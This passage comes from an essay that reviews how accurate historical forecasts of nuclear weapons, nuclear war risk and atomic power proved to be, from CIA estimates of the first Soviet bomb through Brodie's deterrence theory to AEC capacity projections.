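Of the forecasts in the table, only Vandenberg's was too early. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were about two years late, and the CIA's most probable date was nearly four years late. The CIA's forecasts didn't become more accurate as the test approached. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of sixty years of nuclear forecasts, finds the same two dates in a CIA report issued five days before the explosion. *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) cites another CIA estimate, from July 1949, that ruled out a Soviet bomb before mid-1951.

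Gordin finds that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew, as most commentators did not, that his organization had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He also understood how much industry a bomb required and had asked American manufacturers whether the Soviet Union could match it.

According to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*, an official at the chemical company DuPont said the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". At a government meeting in June 1945, DuPont's president estimated that they would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, which made plutonium, if they already had the basic plans. The vice-president of Union Carbide estimated that a plant like the one that separated uranium by gas diffusion would take them at least ten years.

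The Soviet Union needed only one of these plants to make a bomb. Its first bomb used plutonium, and the DuPont president's estimate for that route was nearly right. His estimate was conditional on the Soviets getting certain information, and their spies in the Manhattan Project had supplied much of it. Groves knew more about the spying than almost anyone, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it. Houghton attributes this to Groves assuming that the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had.

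But Groves was right about the obstacles. According to Gordin, scarce uranium and ruined industry slowed the Soviet project most. Groves failed to foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them, by seizing factories in Eastern Europe and making a poor population go without. Gordin therefore thinks the physicists came closer mainly because the science was the one part that terror could not speed up. That seems a little unfair to Bethe and Seitz, whose article considered industrial ability and access to uranium. Bethe also fits Gordin's pattern poorly, because he had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos and knew a great many secrets. With so few forecasters, the pattern is at most suggestive.

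Gordin also found that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept moving later. The CIA's two dates fit this pattern, since mid-1950 was five years after the first American bombs and mid-1953 was five years after the estimate.

Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb". Some may have meant knowing how to make one, and others a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or an aircraft that could carry a bomb to America. Few said which. When many informed people gave the same number, they seemed to confirm one another, but they may have been answering different questions. Their employers' interests also affected their forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured early dates, and the Navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, favoured late ones.

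Houghton later argued in a book that American intelligence failed because the government broke up the centralized system Groves had run during the war. The reviewers in Jackson and colleagues are not persuaded. One, Tim McDonnell, points out that Americans learned the truth about the German project by invading Germany and questioning its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Two others blame the government for shutting scientists out after the war. The table gives that view only mixed support, because Szilard and Bethe did fairly well but Compton and Oppenheimer, who were at least as eminent, did not.

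A simple extrapolation from the Manhattan Project would have been more accurate than every forecast in the table. The project took about three and a half years, so anyone who assumed that the Soviets would start when Hiroshima was bombed and work at the same speed would have predicted a Soviet bomb in early 1949, about six months too soon. This accuracy would have been partly luck, because the prediction relied on a single earlier case and Soviet physicists had in fact started during the war. The same rule would have done badly afterwards, since no later country has built a bomb as fast as the Americans did.

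### Too many missiles

By contrast, American analysts overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have. In December 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, forecast that the country would have up to 500 in place by mid-1961, when it actually had four. The 1960 estimate forecast about 700 by mid-1963, but Yusuf puts the actual number in the mid-1960s at 209.

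Although analysts overestimated in other cases, they underestimated the Soviet force of medium-range missiles throughout the Cold War. One likely reason for both errors is that they had a better idea of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce than of which ones Soviet leaders would choose to buy.

In the late 1960s some forecasters expected the Soviet Union to build as many as 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles, and it ended up with about 100. Yusuf counts this as a major miscalculation, but the Soviet Union had by then signed a treaty with the United States limiting such defences, so nobody can know how many launchers it would otherwise have built. He also argues that exaggerated forecasts both encouraged arms control and gave the United States a reason to build more weapons than it needed to deter an attack.

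### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975, 15 or 20" (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). In a later answer, he said he could see the possibility that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons (quoted in Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012).

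The four countries with nuclear weapons in 1963 were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By 1970 China had tested a bomb and Israel had almost certainly built one, bringing the total to six. India's test in 1974 made it seven. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, for a total of nine in 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up.

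Kennedy's figures were far too high, but his forecast is hard to call wrong, because he said "may", gave no probability, and made the figures for 1970 and 1975 conditional on American policy failing. People who repeated the warning often dropped these qualifications. Even Yusuf paraphrases it as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states, although Kennedy's count included the four that already existed.

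Other forecasters named countries, which makes them easier to check:

| Forecast | Countries named | Had a bomb by the deadline | Ever had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 that could make a few bombs within 5 years | 2 | 3 |
| Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, 1962 | 10 that could build a bomb by 1971 | 2 | 3 |
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense, February 1963 | 8 that might go nuclear within 10 years | 2 | 4 |
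| Beaton, 1966 | 8 that might go nuclear between 1975 and 1985 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the means and a motive | None given | 2 |

The uncertain case in Beaton's 1966 list is Pakistan, which probably became able to assemble a bomb in the mid-1980s. Beaton also thought that as many as 32 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1995. None of the five lists includes North Korea, though it was a well-known suspect by the time it tested a bomb in 2006.

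### Ability and desire

Many of these forecasts assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it could make its own. But Beaton and Maddox reckoned that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had not done so.

Forecasters who asked whether countries wanted the bomb got useful answers. Beaton and Maddox recorded each country's attitude to the bomb as well as its ability to build one. They described China as wanting nuclear weapons, and India and Israel as creating an option to build them. Of the ten countries they covered, only these three ever built nuclear weapons. Their general forecast was less successful, because they expected India and Israel to keep holding back.

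McNamara's memorandum to Kennedy also rated each possible newcomer's motivation to get the bomb as high for China, moderate to high for Israel and Egypt, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for the rest. China and Israel got the bomb within the ten years. When Kennedy spoke to reporters a month later, he mentioned only how many countries might get the bomb and left out the ratings, which were the more useful half of the forecast.

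If each of McNamara's eight countries had a one-in-four chance of going nuclear within the decade, it would be fair to say that each might do so, but the expected number of new nuclear states would be only two. The actual number was also two. We can't estimate how many possible cases will occur from a list of them without probabilities.

*The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) counts at most 39 states that have ever engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a weapon. Ten of them obtained one and 28 gave up. Of those 28, more gave up after acquiring a research reactor than before. Sweden and Switzerland had advanced industries and did some military nuclear work, but stopped. China, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs although they were poor. A country's ability to build a bomb was therefore a weak predictor of whether it would, because rich countries often didn't want one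 and a determined poor country could eventually get one.

Pelopidas partly blames the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed from biology in 1961. A government has to decide to build a bomb and can change its mind, whereas cells multiply by themselves. The word also suggests a chain reaction in which each new nuclear state prompts its neighbours to build bombs too. Pelopidas's main counterexample is Egypt, which abandoned its programme around 1970, after losing a war to Israel and as Israel's programme was becoming better known. Such chains have sometimes happened, as when India moved towards a weapon after China's test and Pakistan followed India. But they have been much shorter than the ones forecasters drew up in the 1970s, which ran through as many as eleven countries.

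South Africa's announcement in 1993 that it had dismantled its bombs surprised experts as much as any new test had, but Pelopidas finds that they remember unexpected bombs much better than unexpected restraint. This selective memory makes the next alarming forecast seem more reasonable than the record justifies.

### Pessimistic lists and accurate assessments

Yusuf's main finding is that forecasts of proliferation were persistently too pessimistic. If every country that forecasters had ever considered a top suspect had built a bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear states by 2009. Most of the countries on forecasters' lists never started a weapons programme. In the forecasts he surveyed, no one questioned whether the bomb would spread, and the optimists hoped only to slow its spread.

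The predicted dates were also inaccurate. In 1957 American intelligence put China's first test after 1967, and in 1960 it moved the date to between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 it said the test might come several years after 1963. China tested in October 1964 and used enriched uranium, although every estimate had predicted plutonium. By then the Americans were watching closely enough to announce the test a few weeks in advance. The 1966 estimate correctly identified India as the next country able to go nuclear, but according to Yusuf, it projected a test in 1967, seven years too early.

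Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, judged American intelligence much more favourably. He split the National Intelligence Estimates on proliferation from 1957 to 1966 into separate assessments of whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. He counted an assessment as correct if it gave odds above 50 percent to something that happened, or below 50 percent to something that did not. Of the 199 assessments he could test, close to 80 percent were correct.

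Accuracy improved greatly over the period this average covers. According to Miller's online appendix, 39 percent of assessments were correct in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, and the rate stayed above 80 percent in 1961 and 1963. Calibration improved as well. When analysts stated something as certain, they were right 6 times out of 14 in 1957 and 1958, and 29 times out of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

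A forecaster might do well by always saying no, since most countries don't seek nuclear weapons. According to the counts in the appendix, always saying no would have been right about 58 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958, better than the analysts' 49 percent. From 1960 to 1966, the analysts were right 87 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for always saying no. The assessments are not independent, though, since West Germany and Japan account for 40 of them.

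Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early failures. In the 1950s they repeatedly and wrongly judged that seven friendly or neutral countries wanted the bomb: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. In the 1960s they judged the same seven much more accurately. Several other explanations fit less well. Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, but only after the improvement had begun. Spy satellites arrived in 1959 but photographed nuclear sites in places such as China and India, not in those seven countries. Membership of the board that supervised the estimates didn't change noticeably between 1958 and 1960. The analysts didn't become vaguer either, since the share of assessments too vague to test was slightly lower in the 1960s. They did worse, however, when they gave a more specific period than the usual ten years.

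Miller's scores and Yusuf's finding of pessimism can both be right because they mostly measure different things. Yusuf included academics and journalists as well as officials, and found the independent experts gloomier. He also considered the date of a first test, while Miller mostly scored whether a country sought the bomb within a decade. Most importantly, Miller left out 54 assessments that used words such as "could" or "might", because no outcome could prove them wrong. Alarming lists consist largely of such statements. An analyst who wrote that ten countries might build a bomb, but correctly judged that eight of them would not, would look like a pessimist in Yusuf's survey and a good forecaster in Miller's scoring.

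Yusuf and Miller seem to disagree about the years after 1965, when Yusuf thinks intelligence agencies became as pessimistic as everyone else. Miller scored one estimate from those years, written in 1974, and found 89 percent of its assessments correct. Yusuf's main example from the period is the CIA's 1975 list, which covers countries with the means and a motive to build the bomb and isn't a prediction that all of them would.

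Alex Bollfrass compared Western intelligence services' records for an article in Good Authority and reports an error in the opposite direction. By his count, British and American estimates were well over 90 percent correct, but since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. He was studying how well agencies tracked the progress of nuclear programmes, and they could be slow to notice Pakistan's progress even if commentators were too quick to assume that Sweden would start a programme.

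### Specialists and generalists over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues tested much longer-range forecasts with their two lists of possible nuclear powers. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, giving probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen of the 47 counted as specialists because they had worked on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. The others were well-educated generalists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and chose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points.

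These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Period | Always forecasting no change | Always forecasting the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Over 10 and 25 years, both groups beat the base rate, even though the researchers had calculated that rate with hindsight. Specialists did better than generalists. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9 percent to countries that did not, while generalists gave 52 percent and 13 percent. When specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. Both groups still overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread over 25 years.

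The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes, but specialists in those subjects did no better than anyone else. Expertise may have helped more with nuclear forecasts because a nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists know how to read.

The study is encouraging but small. All the successes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, which were already strong suspects, so a specialist who was right about three countries would look very good. When the researchers recoded the outcomes as if Iran had obtained a bomb, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. They also concede that they chose slow-moving questions in a fairly calm period to give the forecasters a chance. At best, the result shows that some people, given a list of countries, could tell the likely candidates from the unlikely ones 25 years ahead. The study did not test whether they could think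 of a candidate missing from the list.

### Whether the warnings helped

Kennedy gave his warning to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. McNamara's memorandum compared how far the bomb would spread with and without a test ban. Within five months of Kennedy's news conference, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, followed in 1968. The forecast may therefore look too high partly because it helped prevent the spread it predicted.

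In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the result to preventive measures, including treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions for countries caught trying to build a bomb. West Germany, for example, held back partly because it feared how its allies would react. The American estimates of 1963 to 1966 correctly predicted this, and Miller, in an appendix, judges their reasoning largely sound.

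American protection did not stop Britain or France from building the bomb, and Egypt gave up seeking it without a reliable promise of protection from anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, too late to explain why Kennedy's figure for that year was wrong. American analysts had already judged in 1960 that most of the countries they examined would not seek the bomb in the next ten years, and they were usually right. The partial test ban is also a weak explanation, since it still allowed underground tests, and analysts wrote in 1964 that it would not seriously hinder a small weapons programme. Prevention is a better explanation for the decades after 1970, when the treaty was in force and the United States could threaten allies that sought the bomb.

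It is harder to show that alarming forecasts prompted the efforts to prevent the bomb's spread. The United States promised to defend Western Europe in 1949, before anyone drew up lists of future nuclear states, and it had other obvious reasons to keep their number small. Yusuf finds that policy followed the forecasts in some periods but not in others.

Exaggerated warnings also did harm. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Pelopidas writes that when the invaders found no such programme, many experts first suggested that Iraq had hidden its weapons or moved them to Syria.

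## What the bomb would do to war

Forecasts of how many states would have the bomb did not cover what those states would do with it. Scientists on the bomb project were thinking about that more than a year before Hiroshima. Niels Bohr, who joined them after escaping from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, reported in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) that the project had needed "a much smaller effort than might have been anticipated" and that easier ways of making the explosive kept turning up. Five years earlier he had thought that building a bomb would take a whole country's industry. If it took much less, other countries could build one too, and he expected competition.

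Bohr explained the consequences in a memorandum to Roosevelt that July, which he later published in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He wrote that the American lead would be temporary, and that without an agreement on control it might give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". He thought control would work only if every country opened its laboratories, factories and military preparations to the others. Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to raise the matter with their allies, above all the Soviet Union, before the bomb was ready. By March 1945 he thought an understanding "could hardly fail to result". He warned that if the two countries waited, the offer might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

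In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, a note from September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill refused to tell the world about the project and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. The United States proposed international control in 1946, when it alone had bombs, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Bohr was right about the competition and probably about how a late offer would look, but nobody tested his belief that an early one would succeed. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began from mistaken fears, blames the failure of control on both American lack of interest and Stalin's distrust, and an earlier offer might not have overcome either.

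### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American monopoly could last only a few years, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. The scientists expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" unless nations agreed on control. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

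The Soviet Union tested a bomb just over four years after Hiroshima, so this forecast was more accurate than almost all those Gordin collected. Whether the Soviet Union caught up with the United States by the predicted date depends on the measure. It tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, but its stockpile did not match the American one until the late 1970s.

The report was much less accurate about the weapons. It suggested that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test reached about that level five weeks after the report, and in 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 750 times as powerful.

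Franck and his colleagues also thought that an arms race was likely to lead to war. They rejected the idea that fear of retaliation would keep the peace, because an enemy who expected to be outgunned might be more tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and exploding them all at once. If control failed, the only protection they could suggest was to scatter the country's people and industry so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. Americans did move to the suburbs after the war, but mostly for other reasons, and hydrogen bombs could destroy suburbs as well.

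### Brodie's argument for deterrence

Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, started from much the same facts and reached a different conclusion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013) reports that he switched from sea power to nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima. In *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), he listed what he took to be the bomb's basic properties. One to ten bombs could destroy any city. Bombers on one-way flights could already carry them from one great power to another, and there was plenty of uranium. Beyond a certain number, extra bombs would matter little. If 2,000 were enough to wreck either side's economy, a country with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000.

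He also saw no prospect of an adequate defence. On their best day in 1944, London's defences let through only four of the 101 German flying bombs that approached England, but four atomic bombs would have devastated the city. If a defence had a 96 percent chance of stopping each of 100 bombs independently, its chance of stopping them all would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent. Even at 99 percent per bomb, it would be only 37 percent.

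Brodie's best-known chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), argues that the bomb favours the aggressor, as many scientists had concluded, only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few hours or days later would have gained nothing worth the loss. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. The military's main purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

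Brodie predicted that the bomb would discourage aggression if countries made sure they could still retaliate after an attack, and encourage it if they did not. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written in the late 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter argued that the United States had not met this condition, because few of its bombers would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Missile submarines and buried missiles removed much of the danger in the 1960s. Brodie had recommended storing bombs underground at scattered sites, but he gave no large role to the Navy, whose submarines became the hardest part of the force to destroy. He also thought that accurate rockets with a range of thousands of miles were "still very much in the future", but the Soviet Union tested one eleven years later.

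He was right that deterrence would not prevent political crises, and that some governments might use the fear of war for blackmail. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages" when it had only a handful in place.

In *Brodie at the Beginning*, Krepon (2014) concedes that Brodie made some wrong predictions but concludes that "nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future". People single Brodie out partly because they know how things turned out. But he gave his reasons, and most of them hold up, so his success is much less likely to be luck than Wells's date of 1933 is.

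### World government or catastrophe

Other forecasters thought the world could not go on for long with rival states holding nuclear weapons. Einstein told *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that war was inevitable while powerful sovereign nations existed, and called for a world government. He did not say when war would come, so no period of peace can prove him wrong.

In a passage from about 1950, quoted by the Cato Institute, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted one of three outcomes before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs": human life would end, civilization would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. None of these happened. His exception for the unforeseeable doesn't apply, because Brodie had already described another possibility in 1946.

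In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. None went off in war or by accident during that time. Governments exploded hundreds in tests, but Snow was not talking about tests. A failed forecast of 100 percent gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war. Snow and others wanted to persuade governments to limit their weapons, which gave them a reason to sound more certain than the evidence allowed.

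Neither world government nor the abolition of nuclear weapons ever came close to happening. Frederick Dunn's introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* gives a good reason why abolition was difficult. The fewer bombs remained, the more a state could gain by secretly making some, so each government would want very strong guarantees before giving up its own. Time's review highlighted the book's related argument that a world with only one nuclear power would be more dangerous than an arms race.

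The American scholar Michael Mandelbaum predicted in 1983 that the world would follow "a middle path between nuclear war and nuclear disarmament", with the superpowers still deterring each other. Yusuf presents this as one of the few calm views at a time when most independent experts expected a relentless arms race and growing instability. Mandelbaum's prediction has held for 43 years, although the United States and Russia have cut their stockpiles by more than four-fifths. His task was easier than Brodie's because he could extrapolate from 38 years of experience.

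### Why some of these forecasts succeeded

| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The American monopoly would last only a few years | Franck and colleagues | Right |
| Without agreed controls, states would race to build bombs | Bohr; Franck and colleagues | Right |
| An early approach to the allies would bring agreement | Bohr | Never tested |
| Cities would have no adequate defence | Brodie and colleagues | Right for a large attack |
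| The main use of the bomb would be to deter attack | Brodie | Right about its use; its effect on peace is disputed |
| World government, barbarism or extinction by 2000 | Russell | Wrong |
| Several weapons would go off by 1970 | Snow | Wrong |
| Neither nuclear war nor disarmament | Mandelbaum | Right so far |

A Hoover Institution commentary on *The Absolute Weapon* disputes the claim about defence, arguing that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were flimsily built and unprepared, and that a bomb of that size may do little damage to a hardened target. The point about hardened targets is true of bunkers and missile silos, but no country has hardened a large city, and hydrogen bombs made doing so much harder. Some countries have built missile defences, but none could reliably stop an attack by hundreds of warheads.

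The forecasts of an arms race and of deterrence needed few assumptions. The physics was common knowledge, uranium was widespread, and one bomb could wreck a city. Governments that distrusted each other would therefore want bombs, and leaders would hesitate to attack a country that could destroy their cities in return. Forecasters also had to predict the decisions of only a handful of governments, whereas the electrical reformers had to guess how millions of users would adapt.

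The arms race went ahead even when governments had inaccurate information about their rivals. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union had only 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93.

Brodie's forecast may also have been partly self-fulfilling. One surviving draft of *The Absolute Weapon* is marked "Property of General D. D. Eisenhower", with a date in March 1946, when Eisenhower was head of the US Army. Seven years later he became president and took charge of American nuclear strategy.

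No one could predict from the same physical facts whether the arms race would end in war, and Brodie and the Franck committee disagreed about it. The outcome depended on accidents and on how a few leaders behaved in a crisis. Deterrence may not be the main reason for the peace between the superpowers. Mandelbaum himself wrote in 1981 that the tanks, artillery and bombers of the Second World War might have been frightening enough to keep the peace. Nuclear weapons also failed to prevent some attacks on countries that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized British islands in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought each other in 1999, when both had the bomb.

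### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. This is weak evidence against all but the most extreme forecasts of nuclear war.

Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since 1949, when a second country got the bomb. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through 77 years without a war is (1 − r)⁷⁷:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
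|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

A risk of 10 percent a year is almost impossible to reconcile with the record. So is Snow's forecast, since even a 99 percent chance of an explosion within ten years would imply a yearly risk of about 37 percent. But the record is only twice as likely at 0.1 percent a year as at 1 percent, and those two rates imply very different risks over the next century. Even at 1 percent a year, there was about an even chance of no nuclear war between 1949 and now, so someone who warned of that risk in 1949 could have been right.

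The risk of nuclear war has varied from year to year. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at "between 1/3 and even". While American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine during that crisis, its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

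Near misses suggest that the risk of nuclear war was higher than the peaceful record alone would indicate, but in each one someone prevented war in time. If there had been ten crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war, the world would have had less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding war. With a 5 percent chance of war in each, its chance of avoiding war would have been 60 percent. So either Kennedy's estimate for Cuba was too high or few other crises were as dangerous.

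Another objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back will find that there hasn't been one, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad, for instance, may still reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he would not have been alive to notice if they had killed him.

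The objection has much less force for wars that leave many survivors, as most nuclear wars probably would. Suppose many worlds face the same annual risk of nuclear war, and a war leaves half as many people to look back on the period. At a risk of 1 percent a year, 63 percent of the people looking back would see 77 years of peace. At 3 percent a year, 17 percent would. They would still be 3.6 times as likely to see peace at the lower risk, compared with 4.8 times if war did not reduce the number of people looking back.

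### Expert forecasts to 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. It asked them for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

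| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over the period, the experts' median is a risk of about 0.25 percent a year, and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 percent. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the earlier calculation, because a single bomb on a city might kill far fewer than 10 million people. The record could not settle the disagreement between the two groups either, because the chance of 77 years without such a catastrophe would be 82 percent at the experts' rate and 96 percent at the superforecasters'.

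The more worried participants pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technologies and weakening arms control. The less worried pointed to the long record of non-use and to leaders' wish to survive, much as Brodie had. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe and that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people would triple it. About 15 percent of participants said that an accidental nuclear explosion would lower their forecast, because it might frighten governments into acting.

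Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The superforecasters' good record comes mainly from questions that looked one to six months ahead, so it may not hold for twenty-year forecasts. Specialists have given higher probabilities before. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 experts gave a median probability of 20 percent to a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but that is only weak evidence against a 20 percent forecast.

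## Atomic power as the next source of cheap energy

The discovery of fission made both bombs and power stations possible, and in the United States the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both. The government could pay for the bombs it wanted, but nuclear electricity had to compete with coal. Forecasters therefore had to predict costs, demand and the choices of many separate utilities, much as they had with electric light in the 1880s.

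### Too cheap to meter

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, made the best-known forecast in a speech to science writers in September 1954. He expected the next generation to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home, but American households still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. He also predicted an end to great regional famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. Travel has become faster and safer, and American life expectancy has risen from about 70 years to about 79.

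Strauss didn't say what would generate this electricity. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued that he had meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission. The AEC had a secret fusion programme that Strauss championed but could not mention in public. If he meant fusion, the nuclear industry never broke the promise. In 2003 the head of the industry's main lobby group repeated the claim that Strauss had meant fusion.

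Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, rejects this account in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that Strauss was secretly referring to fusion. The staff's notes for the speech dealt with the reactor programme, and the speech itself discussed fission. The fusion story is especially hard to reconcile with what Strauss said a few days later, when reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He replied that power too cheap to meter might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he stressed that fusion power was a very distant prospect.

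The power industry objected to the forecast at the time. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" and said that utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one". The utilities were right that fuel was a small part of the bill, although they had an obvious interest in charging for electricity.

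In *Federal Expenditure Policy for Economic Growth and Stability*, a paper written for Congress in 1957, Mayer estimated that electricity from a nuclear plant built in the 1960s would cost 12 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent), or 10 after selling the plutonium the plant made. Of the 12 mills, 6 would pay for the plant and only 1 for the uranium consumed. Making and reprocessing the fuel would cost more than the uranium. Even free uranium would therefore have cut the cost by only a twelfth, and customers would still have had to pay for power lines.

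Strauss told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, since "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but the AEC later published a series of predictions.

### The capacity forecasts

In its review of 1967, the magazine *Resources* listed four AEC forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by Gielecki and Hewlett, gives a 1972 AEC forecast for 2000, and *The New York Review of Books* gives another from 1974. A gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one large reactor.

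| Forecast made | For the year | Forecast (gigawatts) | Actual (gigawatts) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 1980 | 60 to 90 | 52 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| 1966 | 1980 | 80 to 110 | 52 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 120 to 170, most likely 150 | 52 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825 to 1,500 | 98 | 8 to 15 |
| 1974 | 2000 | 1,000 | 98 | 10 |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate, though it was about a quarter too low. The bottom of the 1964 range was slightly closer, but the middle of that range was much further off. Each revision of the forecast for 1980 raised the figure and made it less accurate, even though the forecasters had more information and were predicting less far ahead. Even the low end of the 1972 forecast was higher than the total capacity of all American power stations in 2000, about 810 gigawatts.

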